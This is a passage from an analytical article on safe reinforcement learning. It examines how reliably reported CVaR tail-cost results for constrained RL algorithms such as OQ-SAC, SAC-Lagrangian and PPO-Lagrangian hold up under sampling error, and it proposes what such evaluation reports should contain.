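| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
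| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

The tails are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, each with a single seed:

- The policy pursues reward only in states from which a trained network predicts that it can avoid violations.
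- The policy observes how much of its budget is left, and receives a penalty in place of reward once it has overspent.
- The weight on cost depends on the CVaR of the last ten training episodes.
- A network predicts the distribution of future cost for each state and action, and training penalises the upper part of it.

On PointGoal1, return fell towards zero as the constraints got tighter, while the CVaR stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

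The paper's own controller, OQ-SAC, adapts ORAC. The paper compares OQ-SAC with two of the standard algorithms on four locomotion and four navigation tasks. In the paper, a method counts as safe on a task only if every seed has an estimated CVaR of at most 25. The table shows the average CVaR and the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
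| HalfCheetah | 0 | 597 ± 425 | 581 ± 185 |
| Hopper | 1.0 ± 1.3 | 97 ± 137 | 18 ± 18 |
| Ant | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 6.1 ± 2.0 | 15 ± 8 |
| Walker2d | 10.7 ± 10.1 | 6.8 ± 9.6 | 54 ± 41 |
| PointGoal2 | 358 ± 51 | 475 ± 111 | 297 ± 47 |
| PointButton1 | 397 ± 111 | 245 ± 65 | 242 ± 51 |
| CarButton1 | 468 ± 24 | 331 ± 70 | 419 ± 31 |
| PointPush1 | 204 ± 139 | 76 ± 18 | 396 ± 89 |

OQ-SAC was safe on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and on four of five seeds on Walker2d. No method was safe on any navigation task. OQ-SAC isn't the only way to control the tails on HalfCheetah and Hopper. It stayed safe on both when either of its two main components was removed, and SAC-Lagrangian became safe on both when its training budget was cut from 25 to 10 or 5, though this was tested with only one seed.

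Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can control the tail of the cost distribution when a policy can reliably produce episodes with both low cost and high return. In 200 further episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with high returns in both. It stayed within budget in only 7% of PointButton1 episodes, and the PointGoal2 episodes that were within budget had almost no return.

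They acknowledge that they can't separate this explanation from the type of task, because every success is in locomotion and every complete failure in navigation. They also note that each CVaR estimate averages only ten episodes, that most results use three seeds, and that they fixed OQ-SAC's weight on cost separately for each task. The study doesn't cover policies that work from camera images or tasks with several kinds of cost.

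### Which of these results survive sampling error?

The navigation policies are clearly over budget. The mean cost exceeds 25 in eight of the nine rows of the first table, and CVaR can't be lower than the mean. In seven rows, even the episodes outside the worst 10% average more than 25. The empirical CVaR is biased downward, so correcting it would strengthen the conclusion that these policies are unsafe.

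The standard deviations in the second table also limit how low any one policy's estimate can be. Tetteh and Fleming compute them by dividing by the number of seeds, so with three seeds no value can be more than √2 standard deviations from the average. In ten of the twelve navigation entries, every policy must therefore have an estimate of at least 150, six times the budget. All policies ran on the same 100 evaluation seeds, so an unlucky set of layouts could have raised all the estimates together, but hardly by a factor of six.

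The evidence is weaker for the pattern in the paper's title, a policy that is safe on average but unsafe in the tail. Only three entries in the two tables have a mean cost within budget and a CVaR above it. One is CPO on PointGoal1, with a mean of 19 and a CVaR of 139. These are averages of three runs, and a single run with a mean of 57 and a CVaR of 417 would produce them even if the other two had no cost. The paper's illustration is OQ-SAC on PointPush1, with a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204 ± 139. With a spread that wide, one of the three policies could have a CVaR of only about 7.

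SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1 is a better example. Its CVaR is 76 ± 18, so all three policies have estimates of at least 50. The mean cost averages 8 across the three policies, and none can have a mean above about 15. All three therefore met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. But a single episode with a cost of 500 can raise an estimate by 50, and the published figures don't show how many episodes made up each tail.

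The broader conclusion, that tail costs in navigation tasks can't be controlled without losing return, is also less certain. The stronger constraints were run with one seed per setting, and Tetteh and Fleming present the result as a finding about the configurations they tried. McCarthy and colleagues got a better result on a modified PointGoal1, where 400 steps and a budget of 10 allow the same cost per step. One version of ORAC had a CVaR of 10.0 at α = 0.25, and its return of 32.8 was close to SAC-Lagrangian's 35.1. The worst 10% of episodes can't cost more in total than the worst 25%, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 was at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. Longer training may explain the better result, since these policies trained for five million steps instead of one million. The modified simulation may also be easier.

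The one OQ-SAC policy that failed on Walker2d had a CVaR of 28.3, the average cost of its ten worst episodes out of 100, against a budget of 25. If costs were exponentially distributed, the standard error would be about 3.7, so the policy would be less than one standard error over budget. A heavier tail would make the result even less certain. The policy could easily pass a second test of 100 episodes.

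The same caution applies to some of its competitors. SAC-Lagrangian counts as safe on Walker2d, but its average of 6.8 with a standard deviation of 9.6 is possible only if one of the three policies had a CVaR of about 20 and the other two were close to zero. PPO-Lagrangian counts as unsafe on Ant because at least one seed failed, yet its reported 15 ± 8 means that no seed's figure can be above about 27.5. Requiring every seed to pass is also a stricter test for OQ-SAC on Walker2d, because OQ-SAC has five seeds there and the other methods have three.

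On HalfCheetah, each of three OQ-SAC policies had no violations, and so zero cost, in 100 episodes. With a maximum cost of 1,000, each record is compatible with a CVaR of up to 295 at 95% confidence. The three records can't be pooled as 300 independent episodes because the policies shared their evaluation seeds. The top speed in each episode would be much more informative, because it would show whether a policy stayed well below the speed limit or only just below it.

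For HalfCheetah under SAC-Lagrangian, the reported CVaR of 597 ± 425 gives the average and spread over three training runs. No episode can cost more than 1,000, so these figures are possible only if one policy had a CVaR of about 10 or less and the other two averaged about 890. One policy was apparently safe, two were far over budget, and none was near 597. A 95% interval for the average, based on Student's t distribution, would extend about 1,290 to either side, which is more than the whole possible range.

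**The two-hazard policy.** Tetteh and Fleming also trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, using one seed for each.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes were within budget. The ten worst episodes cost 1,162 in total. Four of these were within budget, at 25 or less each, so the other six must average at least 177 and make up most of the total. If failures always cost about this much, the policy would meet the budget only if it failed in fewer than about 1.4% of episodes. At such a rate, the probability of six or more failures in 100 episodes is less than 0.3%, so the "unsafe" verdict is sound.

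The exact CVaR figure is not well supported. The number of failures in a fresh set of 100 episodes would have a standard deviation of about 2.4, and a change of that size shifts the CVaR by about 44. That is more than the gap between the results for two and four hazards, so sampling error alone could explain why the CVaR doesn't rise steadily with the number of hazards. The return of −0.4 suggests another explanation, which is that the policy never learned the task in this training run. Retraining with more seeds would show which explanation is right.

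### What a report should contain

Several of these checks work only because the published averages happen to rule out most possibilities. Readers could do the checks directly if a report included the following.

- **The cost of every episode**, with its evaluation seed, its length and whether it ended early. The second comparison by Tetteh and Fleming covers 74 policies, so this would be 7,400 costs, which fit in a small text file. Readers could then recompute the CVaR at any α, see whether one episode dominates it, and compare two policies seed by seed.
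- **The mean cost and CVaR of each trained policy**, listed individually. For three seeds this takes hardly more space than an average with a standard deviation. Tetteh and Fleming plot the individual results for the locomotion tasks, where they reveal much more than the averages do.
- **The tail count next to α**, along with the number of tail episodes that had any cost. A CVaR of 100 from ten episodes that each cost 100 is much stronger evidence than the same figure from one episode that cost 1,000.
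- **An interval for each policy's CVaR, and a separate one for the average over training seeds.** If a policy had no failures, the first should be the exact binomial limit.

Raw costs also allow a simple test that doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. If a policy's true CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 25, no more than 2.5% of its episodes can cost over 100. The probability of seeing seven or more such episodes in a test of 100 is then at most about 1.3%.

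Low cost alone doesn't make a policy useful. In another comparison by Tetteh and Fleming, WCSAC met the tail budget on Ant with every seed, but its average return was −683. They therefore recommend reporting how often episodes stay within budget and the return those episodes achieve. Bates and colleagues recommend publishing the variation between training runs alongside the CVaR.
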